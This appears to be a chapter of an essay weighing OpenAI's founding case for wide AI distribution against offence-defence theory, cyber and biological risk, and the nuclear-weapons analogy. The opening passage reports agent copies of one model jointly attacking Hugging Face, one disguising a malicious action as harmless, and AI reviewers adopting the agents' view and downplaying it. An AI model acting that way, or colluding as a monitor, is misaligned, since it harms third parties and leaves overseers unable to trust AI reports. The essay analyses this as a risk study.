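The incident is not a fair test of Altman's argument. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were apparently copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. They all had similar tasks, and nobody had assigned any of them to guard anything. A researcher also told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. AIs from different makers, whose owners stood to lose from the attack, might well have behaved differently.

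It illustrates Bostrom's point about shared flaws much better. Hundreds of copies of one model do not make hundreds of independent judgements, so if one copy was disposed to go along with the group, most of the others probably were too. METR also notes reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so the habit of making contact is not limited to OpenAI's models.

AIs did help people find out what had happened. METR had about 1,300 very long records to examine and gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR judged that a similar investigation would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time available. But these readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were examining. One of them failed to make clear that an agent had passed off a malicious action against Hugging Face as harmless. METR had another copy review the case, and it suggested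 that the first reader might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the action. METR found no specific instance of its AI readers lying but could not rule it out, particularly because the same model had taken part in the activity under investigation.

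## Whether defenders can keep up with attackers

Altman told Levy that the good majority would restrain people like Dr. Evil, but he did not say what resources this would take. A lock protects a householder from burglars only if the householder can afford it and burglars find it hard to open. The resources needed depend on the offence–defence balance, a concept from the study of war that compares how hard it is to attack and to defend.

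Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, wrote the founding article on the subject, "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", in 1978. Writing about armies, he said that attack has the advantage when a state can destroy its neighbour's army and take its land more easily than it can protect its own. He divided this into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack it. The second is whether a state gains by striking first, given the forces both sides already have.

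Most later writers kept to the question of cost. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defending forces, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defence is cheaper than attack.

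Jervis thought that when defence is easier than attack, small states can hold off large ones, and a state can make itself secure without endangering its neighbours much. OpenAI's founders hoped for roughly the same among people, so that someone whose AI runs on a few chips could live safely alongside a company with a million chips. When attack is easier, wars tend to be short and profitable, and even a peaceful state has a reason to strike before its neighbour does. Jervis added that it matters whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress is clearly defensive, but an AI that finds flaws in software can be used for attack or defence, so people who acquire one for protection may look like a threat.

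*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which making attack easier does not always increase harm. Two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and less damaging. This offers little reassurance about Dr. Evil, since a small group bent on destruction does not fight the kind of war the model describes.

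Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that the offense-defense balance is always specific to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Protection may be cheap against one kind of attack but ruinously expensive against another. As an example of the second case, Bostrom imagined that mature biotechnology makes it inexpensive to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remains prohibitively costly. In a world with many independent powers, he expected somebody to release the organism eventually, whether by accident, as part of a blackmail attempt, in a war, or out of a wish for the apocalypse, and the risk would grow with the number of actors who had the technology. He added that even if attack does not have this advantage in biology, it might in computer warfare, nanotechnology,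 drones, or something that a superintelligence invents.

### How good the defence has to be

A small model shows how much the founders were asking of defence. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that *n* actors have a powerful AI, that each attempts a catastrophe in a given year with probability *p*, and that defence stops a share *d* of the attempts. Each actor then causes a catastrophe with probability *p*(1 − *d*). If the actors behave independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds in a given year is

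risk = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*

If *p* is one in a thousand, we can compare the result with the case of a sole owner of AI who has a 5% chance of misusing it in a given year, with nobody able to resist.

| Actors with AI | Yearly risk without defence | Risk if defence stops 90% | Risk if defence stops 99% | Defence needed to match the sole owner's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% | none |
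| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 95% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% | 99.95% |

With ten actors, dispersal is safer than a sole owner even if there is no defence, but with a thousand it is safer only if defence stops more than about 95% of attempted attacks. The founders treated the case for breaking a monopoly and the case for giving AI to as many people as possible as the same. On these numbers, the case for breaking a monopoly is strong, but the case for giving AI to as many people as possible depends almost entirely on how good the defence is.

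The comparison also assumes that a sole owner is fifty times as likely to misuse AI as an ordinary holder is to attempt a catastrophe. If the owner's probability were also one in a thousand, distributing AI among a thousand actors would be safer only if defenders stopped more than 99.9% of attempts. The argument therefore depends on power corrupting people or attracting people who are already corrupt. Hibbard argued for something like this, and there is plenty of historical evidence for it, but nobody knows whether the right multiple is five or five hundred.

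Altman would probably object to treating *n* and *d* as separate, because he thought giving AI to more people would also produce more defenders. The model allows for this. Ten times as many actors make ten times as many attempts, so wider distribution reduces the risk only if the share of attempts that get through falls to less than a tenth of what it was. If defence stopped 90% before, it now has to stop more than 99%. This is possible in principle, but whenever the number of actors grows, the share of attempts that get through has to shrink by a larger factor.

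The model leaves out several things that matter:

- **Actors influence one another.** A successful attacker may inspire imitators, and AIs with a shared flaw may go wrong together, so the attempts are not independent. A threat of punishment, on which nuclear deterrence relies, would lower *p* without improving *d*.
- **Harms differ in size.** The formula counts a catastrophe as a catastrophe, whether it kills a thousand people or everyone.
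- **Tyranny may last.** A world can recover from many kinds of attack, but a ruler with an unmatched AI might never lose power.

Correcting the last omission helps the founders' case. Suppose that a permanent tyranny is ten times as bad as one successful attack, and that a thousand actors together make one attempt a year on average. Dispersal has the lower expected harm once defence stops half the attempts. If the attack uses Bostrom's organism, however, the harm may be at least as permanent as any tyranny, and defence would have to stop a larger share of attempts. A dispersed world also faces the risk again every year. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in fifty years is about 39%.

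### What happens when both sides invest more

AI may help attackers and defenders equally and still change the balance between them. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software with undiscovered flaws. They found that when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits while overall investment is low, and the defender benefits once it is high enough. They call this pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive".

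Garfinkel and Dafoe's explanation is that an attacker needs only one gap. If a defender has half the money needed for a border wall, an invader can walk around the half that gets built. Doubling the budget closes the border, so the second half of the money is worth far more than the first. They mention the Maginot Line, the French fortifications on the country's eastern border, which did not cover the border with Belgium. Germany took advantage of this gap in 1940. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for the gap, so France might have fared better if both sides had had twice the resources.

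The same reasoning applies to software. In a simplified illustration, which is not Garfinkel and Dafoe's own model, a program has 100 flaws, and a defender and an attacker search for them separately and are equally good at finding them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If each side finds a share *q* of the flaws, the attacker has on average 100 × *q*(1 − *q*) usable flaws.

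| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Better tools for everybody make the defender's position much worse before they improve it. The defender is no safer when both sides find 99% of the flaws than when both find 1%, and ends up safer than at the start only if both find more than 99%. This makes Altman's hope more precise. If everyone has very capable AI, software might become safe even though attackers have the same AI, but the world might have to pass through a dangerous middle stage first.

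Whether defenders reach the safe end depends on conditions outside the table. Programmers keep introducing new flaws, so the search never finishes. The table is also based on defenders repairing each flaw as soon as they find it and searching as hard as the attacker does. A large bank may manage this, but a small hospital with one overworked technician probably won't. The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that it might apply to defence against drone swarms, but that missile defence was unlikely to meet the necessary conditions.

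### When publication helps the defender

OpenAI proposed to publish its work, so the founders' argument also depended on publication helping defenders at least as much as attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined when publication does this. They were responding to AI researchers who justified publishing risky work by comparing it with computer security, where people who discover a flaw usually warn the software's maker first and tell the public later.

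Publication most helps attackers who are capable enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". It makes little difference to those who would have found the knowledge anyway or could not use it. Which attackers fall within the zone depends on what a laboratory publishes. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that could not quite have had the idea themselves, code helps less skilled ones, and trained parameters help people who can't afford the training. Each further degree of openness therefore brings in a different set of possible attackers and defenders.

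Whether defenders can keep up depends mostly on whether a fix exists and how quickly it can spread. In software, programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically over the internet. Attackers might well have found the same flaw on their own. These points make a reasonable case for disclosing a flaw once the software's maker has had time to act.

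Defenders are worse placed in some other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed that many buildings' master-key systems had a weakness, and conceded that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Someone would have had to change the locks by hand in every affected building. Some viruses, including HIV, have no vaccine, so learning more about how to make a pathogen does not necessarily lead to protection. Similarly, knowing how to enrich uranium does not help people build better shelters against nuclear weapons.

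Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI often resembles these harder cases because it can imitate people. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be patched like software. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it could require monitoring ordinary calls and raise false alarms about real people. Attackers can also train their AI against the detector until it evades detection.

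They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse more than it reduced it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. They also rejected the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result. In their view, a researcher should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow, since otherwise everyone can give the same excuse. This poses a problem for OpenAI's founders, who held that AI was coming anyway.

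But Shevlane and Dafoe left out the benefit that the founders cared about most. They analyzed deliberate misuse by attackers and set aside the wider effects of openness, including more civilian control over science. A publication could help criminals somewhat more than it helps their victims and still be worthwhile if it prevented a dictatorship. Reaching that conclusion requires comparing both dangers on the same scale, which the simple model above is meant to do.

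### Computer security in 2026

Kurzweil used computer viruses as his main evidence that defence can keep pace with attack. By 2026 AI was good enough at finding software flaws to test that claim. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform both attack and defence within months.

Defenders seemed to be ahead at first. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The programmers who maintain the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026)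 added in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking programs, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The hacking programs were originally tools for defenders to test their own security.

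This is direct evidence that attackers benefit from open models, but weaker evidence that closing the models would stop them, since some attackers were using closed models through resellers. The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and had no abilities beyond those a typical attacker could already obtain, but worked faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost. The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. In the model, this means that the same people make many more attempts.

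The NCSC's findings also help explain how record repairs and rising attacks could occur together. Software makers were fixing flaws that AI had newly found, while attackers were getting in through old weaknesses that their victims had neglected. A forgotten password-like key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but AI can find it in minutes. The agency wrote that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks were easy to detect, though future tools might be stealthier. Protection was available and mostly affordable, but many organisations had not put it in place. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the NCSC had urged them to get ready for a surge of repairs to address decades of neglect.

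Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can, even if they have the same models. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal, because a break-in either works or it doesn't, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI often has no such measure of success, and it acts on systems that people are using. A faulty repair can shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack would, and Chismon remarked that some board members would see little difference between the two. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defence down.

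His argument applies directly to Altman's because it describes an advantage that attackers would keep even if everyone had equal access to AI. Attackers can let their AI run without supervision because they don't care what it breaks. Defenders could do the same only if their AI were much more reliable, so the balance between attack and defence depends partly on the control problem.

Chismon thought the advantage could be temporary. He recommended starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, while researchers work out how to make autonomous defence safe. The NCSC was also planning Cyber Shield, which The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes as a national network of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government systems and critical infrastructure. Because a government would run it, it is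 more like a police force than the many well-meaning users Altman described.

Earlier hacking tools give some reason for optimism. According to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, programs that automated parts of hacking caused similar alarm when they became widely available in the 2000s. Attackers used them, but serious defenders adopted them too, and they became standard equipment for both. The commentary places the greatest danger in the period before defenders adapt, which fits the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe described. The length of that period is hard to predict this time because attackers' tools are also improving. On 1 December the NCSC published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

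### Telling defenders first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

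By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, this is a good case for holding back. A fix exists, since newer "post-quantum" standards rest on different mathematics, but it spreads slowly. Organisations have to replace the cryptography in a great many systems, and even Anthropic and OpenAI, with all their engineers and advance knowledge, expected to need until the first half of 2027. Full publication would have helped attackers at once and most defenders only later. (If the weaknesses affect encryption, changing the standard also won't protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored.)

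But secrecy can't last long. If two laboratories found such weaknesses independently within a few months, a third may well find them too. The companies acknowledged this, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs." They also pointed out that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them, which is the old argument for publishing ciphers. They tried to keep the benefit of that testing while delaying publication of the results.

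A laboratory that keeps its parameters private can give defenders a similar head start with a whole model by letting the people who maintain important software use it some months before anyone else. This is impossible with an open-weight model, which reaches everybody on the same day. But open models follow closed ones, and Alexander Barry estimated that they lag by six to seven months in computer hacking and defence. Defenders would have about that long, plus any time the laboratory kept the model to itself. That may be enough to repair a widely used program, but it is short for replacing cryptography throughout the economy.

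The episode favours a small number of leading developers over universal access. If everyone had received those models at the same time, any capable attacker could have looked for the same weaknesses while nearly all systems were still exposed. But it also partly supports the founders' fear of a single owner, since a sole developer could have kept the discovery secret and used it against everybody else for years. Because two laboratories could make the discovery, neither could count on being the only one to know, and if one had kept quiet, the other could still have warned the government. That protection requires a few independent and reasonably honest laboratories, but not universal access.

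### Biology

Repairs are much slower in biology than in software. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, but no country authorised a fully tested vaccine until almost eleven months later. That was extremely fast for a vaccine, yet well over a million people had already died, and health workers still had to vaccinate billions of people one at a time. AI may make vaccine design much faster, but it does less to speed up clinical trials and manufacturing or to persuade people who refuse the injection.

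The world has probably avoided deliberate epidemics more because few people are both able and willing to cause one than because its defences are good. In the model, *d* is low and so is the number of capable actors. Widely shared AI would raise that number if it could turn a novice into a competent biologist.

Hong and colleagues tested a version of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting a set of tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not significant either.

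This result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, and it suggests that written advice does not easily make up for a lack of practical skill. Goertzel and Pitt had made a similar observation about terrorists. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also studied novices, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe would expect people who already have some training to benefit most. The models the participants used were more than a year out of date by the end of 2026.

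Later risk assessments are less comforting. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known types. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and its assessments do not measure how many more people could cause an epidemic. Still, a company that sells access to a model can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but it cannot do this once people have downloaded the model.

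Some defences do not depend on treating everyone. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders they receive, better ventilation reduces the spread of many airborne diseases at once, and routine sewage testing can reveal an outbreak early. The d/acc programme would build such defences before anyone needs them. But they take years to install, and governments or large institutions have to pay for them, so distributing AI widely does not automatically produce them.

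The founders proposed to distribute general AI, which can be used in any field. Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe will presumably choose the field with the weakest defences. Suppose defences stop 99% of attacks on computers but only half of biological attacks. If all the attackers in the earlier example turned to biology, the yearly risk from a thousand actors would be 39% instead of 1%, however well computers were defended.

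## The comparison with nuclear weapons

On 3 August 2014, sixteen months before OpenAI's launch, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and urged great care with AI, which he called "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also quotes a second post from that day, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main system.) Once Musk was co-chairing a company that promised to share its work with everyone, critics asked why anyone would give away something more dangerous than a nuclear bomb.

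### The Model T bomb

Scott Alexander opened his post of 17 December 2015 by putting the question as a parable. The setting comes from H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which predicted atomic bombs small enough to carry in a handbag. In the parable, some influential people take this prediction seriously and fear that the first nation to get the bomb will rule the world. In 1920 they start their own Manhattan Project. Their physicists learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is so scarce that one country or coalition could own all of it, and the fear of atomic despotism grows.

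Then the physicists find a design that needs no uranium. Anyone who understands the principles can build it from parts of a Ford Model T, but unless the builder gets it exactly right, it usually explodes on the workbench and destroys the whole hemisphere. The elites are delighted that no country can monopolise the bomb any more. They send instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

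Later in the Slate Star Codex post, Alexander agreed with Musk's remark and concluded that AI "probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should." The parable was closer to the facts than he could have known, because Altman had privately proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that May.

A blogger who invested in AI start-ups made the same objection more plainly on 26 December, asking whether it would make sense to open-source nuclear technology on the theory that a few bad people would have bombs but more good people would too. That theory is Altman's answer to the Dr. Evil question with bombs in place of AIs. The blogger thought AI was even more dangerous to give away, because an AI that began improving itself a few hours before its rivals might gain a lead that nobody could close. If AI did not accelerate like that, the blogger argued, others would soon catch up with the leader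 and the world would not need OpenAI.

This dilemma is too simple. A company with far more chips than anyone else might stay ahead for years without any sudden acceleration, which is roughly what the founders feared from Google. If the first AI does win permanently, its owner matters a great deal. The blogger was not very worried about this, because Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg seemed likely to be thoughtful owners. Musk's talks with Page had convinced him of the opposite about Page, so the disagreement was at least as much about Page as about the comparison with nuclear weapons.

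### How alike the two technologies are

Without the story, the objection runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI could be as destructive as nuclear weapons, or more so.
2. Nobody should give everyone the means to use a technology that destructive.
3. OpenAI's plan would give everyone the means to use advanced AI.
4. Therefore OpenAI should not carry out its plan.

For bombs, the second premise seems too obvious to need defending, partly because of other facts about bombs, such as their lack of peaceful uses. These facts may not hold for AI.

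The first premise is a forecast, as Musk acknowledged by saying "potentially". Physicists can measure what a bomb does, while no AI has yet caused destruction on that scale. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a mid-2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, points out that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's standing, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The commentary allows that a superintelligence might be an exception. A government can therefore sensibly refuse to share any bomb, but a rule about AI needs a capability threshold. Nothing OpenAI could have published in 2015 came near a plausible threshold. The critics were objecting to what it would do later if it kept its promise.

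The comparison understates the problem of copying. Anyone who downloads a model has a working copy, while someone who learns how a bomb works still does not have a bomb. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device. Nobody can recall a model after its release, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, emphasises. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990. Users can also get round the developer's safeguards, for instance by training the model further.

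Scarce materials have done more than secrecy to keep nuclear weapons rare. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and only nine states have the weapons. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But AI Frontiers argues that chips are unlikely to limit the spread of AI as uranium has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of chips to China, Chinese manufacturers may eventually make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Moonshot, for example, matched Grok 4 with a small fraction of the computation. Nobody has found a way to make a similar cut in the uranium needed for a bomb.

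The comparison is weakest on peaceful uses. In *AI Am Become Death* (2026), Siegler asks what positive use an atom bomb has, and wants people to drop the analogy because AI plainly has many. A government can keep its bomb designs secret without the public losing anything, but the public would lose a good deal if nobody could use AI to develop medicines or write software. Even Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

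Nuclear energy also has peaceful uses, and governments shared reactors. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Inspectors can look for plutonium missing from a reactor, but they may have nothing to look for with a general AI, because the same model helps a chemist make a drug or a poison. The objection is therefore strongest when it concerns AI built as a weapon. Bostrom kept to this narrower claim in an interview with the Financial Times. *Artificial intelligence* (Thornhill, 2016) quotes him as saying that he knew nobody who "advocates that software for lethal autonomous weapons should be open-sourced".

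AI can also help defend against an attack, whereas a nuclear weapon mostly deters one through the threat of retaliation and does little to protect a country's cities if deterrence fails. For example, an AI can repair a flaw before another AI exploits it. Altman's good majority could therefore use its AIs to prevent harm, though whether it could keep up with the attackers depends on the field.

The parable differs most from real bombs in how it treats accidents. Making a nuclear weapon explode is hard, and a faulty one usually fizzles. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom found a better parallel in the history of nuclear tests. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the Manhattan Project's physicists, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists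 expected their Castle Bravo test to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, with a range of 4 to 8 million. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Fallout poisoned nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the physicists made their mistake in the second calculation and not in the first. Their mistake is much closer to what people fear from superintelligence than a workbench explosion is, because competent people tested something new without noticing an error in their analysis. It also shows that keeping a technology among a few experts does not prevent such errors, since neither test involved open publication.

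### What the parable stipulates

Anyone can build Alexander's imaginary bomb, and when it fails it usually destroys everyone. Real bombs have neither property. Changing one property at a time shows how much the comparison depends on each.

| | A failed device does limited damage | A failed device destroys everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Few can build it** | The real nuclear age | Every builder is a danger, including a sole owner |
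| **Anyone can build it** | Malicious builders are the main danger | Alexander's parable |

Even rare failures could be catastrophic if enough people tried to build the bomb. The world had very roughly 400 million households in 1920. If one in a million made an attempt, and each attempt had only a 1% chance of destroying everyone, the chance of surviving all 400 attempts would be 0.99^400, or about 2%. If ten governments made one attempt each, the chance of survival would be about 90%. Altman's assurance that most people are good does not address this risk, because nobody in either example wants to hurt anyone.

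For AI, the first property would mean that an ordinary person could build a superintelligence from published work. The second would mean that AI improves too fast to correct and that its makers cannot control it. The parable is therefore a good test of the founders' plan only for AI that is fast-improving, uncontrollable and easy to build. Alexander acknowledged this limit, granting that the plan made more sense if progress was slow.

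He thought the mere possibility settled the question because the dangers on the other side were so much smaller. He wrote that even if Google secretly built an AI that could overpower the US government, Larry Page might not be a worse ruler than some of the alternatives, and that this was not on the same scale as the probable destruction of humanity. Someone who considers a permanent dictatorship nearly as bad as extinction would need to know how likely each is, which the parable cannot establish.

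As of late 2026, the first property does not hold for the most powerful AI. The LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that current open models cannot start a runaway cycle of self-improvement, because they are not capable enough and because smaller laboratories lack the enormous compute the research would take. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits the figures on who owns the chips. This may change, since the compute needed to reach any given level of ability keeps falling.

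### Bombs made of glass, metal and a battery

Bostrom later imagined a world with only the first of Alexander's two properties. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In Bostrom's scenario, he also realises that anyone could set one off by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard might try to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, but he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret further. The government might close every physics department, but the dismissed students would try to guess why. Other countries would make the discovery for themselves.

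Once people knew how to build the bomb, some would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, governments confiscate glass and batteries, execute people who hide them, and keep everyone under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb.

He uses the story to explain the hypothesis in his title, which is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even crimes that nearly everyone abhors, and no institution can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event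 at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question.

How easy a weapon is to make matters as much as how destructive it is. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to produce one small, bulky bomb. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. For AI, it is therefore more useful to ask how much harm one group can do with a published model, and how much skill and time the model saves it, than to ask whether AI is "like nuclear weapons".

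Bostrom's story weakens the argument of OpenAI's founders, because a good majority with bombs of its own cannot stop the few who want to use theirs. But it also gives little support to Alexander's side. In Alexander's parable, the catastrophe happens because the elites post instructions they could have kept secret, whereas in Bostrom's story Szilard does keep quiet and it makes little difference in the end. Bostrom's remedy is extremely effective policing and global governance, which is a large concentration of power of the sort that OpenAI was founded to avoid. According to a summary of *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology was moving towards "easy nukes" and warned against relying too much on governance.

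### The American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, so those years are a real test of what happens when one party gets such a weapon first. Alexander remarked that, apart from bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it mostly failed to press its advantage and let the Russians steal the plans. He wrote that by 2015 countries from Israel to North Korea had the bomb and "things are pretty okay". He concluded that fear of a monopoly is a poor reason for desperate measures.

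The example deserves some weight, but it is a single case and a favourable one. The monopolist was a democracy, its arsenal was small at first, and its lead was short. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb within another year or two even without its spies. A bomb is also a clumsy tool for a tyrant, who can threaten a city with it but cannot use it to collect taxes or find dissidents. AI could do both. (Bostrom made a related point against openness in 2016, when he asked Thornhill whether it was good to hand potential despots better means of detecting conspiracies.)

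Alexander's example can also support the opposite conclusion. If things are pretty okay with nine nuclear states, then the spread of the bomb proved survivable too, at least when it was slow and limited to governments.

### Whether more bombs made the world safer

Kenneth Waltz, the theorist of the balance of power, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that gradual spread is better than no spread. He reasoned that wars usually begin because someone expects to win with tolerable losses. Nuclear weapons make that mistake difficult, because a leader can see without comparing armies in detail that a few surviving enemy warheads could destroy the country's main cities. Waltz also thought that nuclear threats had worked better when only one country could make them, and suggested that Truman's may have got Soviet troops out of Azerbaijan in 1946. This gives some support to the founders'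 dislike of monopoly and to Musk's idea that power over others comes from having what they lack.

But Waltz set conditions that their plan does not meet. He rejected rapid spread, because states need time to learn to live with the weapons, and he imagined a world of ten to eighteen nuclear states. He relied on leaders who "want to have a country that they can continue to rule", but a terrorist or a runaway AI has no country to rule. He also gave half the credit for the long peace to there being only two great powers. With several, he wrote, dangers are diffuse and it is unclear who should deal with them. That problem would presumably be worse in a world with millions of AI owners.

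Waltz required three things of a deterrent force. Part of it must be able to survive an attack, it must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and nobody must be able to set it off by accident or without authority. The last requirement is especially hard to meet with AI because, if the control problem is unsolved, the weapon itself may act without authority.

The American political scientist Scott Sagan answered Waltz in his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book the two men wrote together. Sagan accepts that a perfectly rational state would meet the three requirements, but points out that large organisations look after the weapons. These organisations follow routines, search for information only where they are used to looking, and pursue their own interests. He also argues that military officers are more inclined than civilians to favour a preventive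 war, partly because they are trained to think about defeating the enemy and to leave the peace afterwards to politicians. Sagan looks for these faults first in the United States, where civilian control of the military is strong, and expects them to be worse in countries where it is weak.

In one alarming error, in November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed them data from a training exercise. Officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack. Waltz could say that the system worked, and Sagan could reply that it should not have needed to. Sagan compared the superpowers' experience to "walking across thin ice", which two countries managed once. *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, called the debate unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

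Sagan's argument applies to AI better than Waltz's, because it depends only on organisations making mistakes, not on a particular kind of weapon. OpenAI's failure to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face was one such mistake. Sagan wanted fewer countries to own nuclear weapons, but he also wanted the existing nuclear powers to keep small arsenals and store the warheads away from the missiles, under civilian control. The equivalent for AI would be tighter limits on the leading laboratories, whether or not they publish anything.

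### The comparison since 2023

In 2015 the critics compared AI to nuclear weapons to argue against giving it away. Since then people, including some of the founders, have mostly used the comparison to argue for regulating AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, and that Altman suggested an American agency like the one that regulates nuclear power plants. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Demis Hassabis has also cited the IAEA as an example. Such agencies decide who may handle a dangerous technology and under what conditions, whereas the 2015 argument was to "empower as many people as possible".

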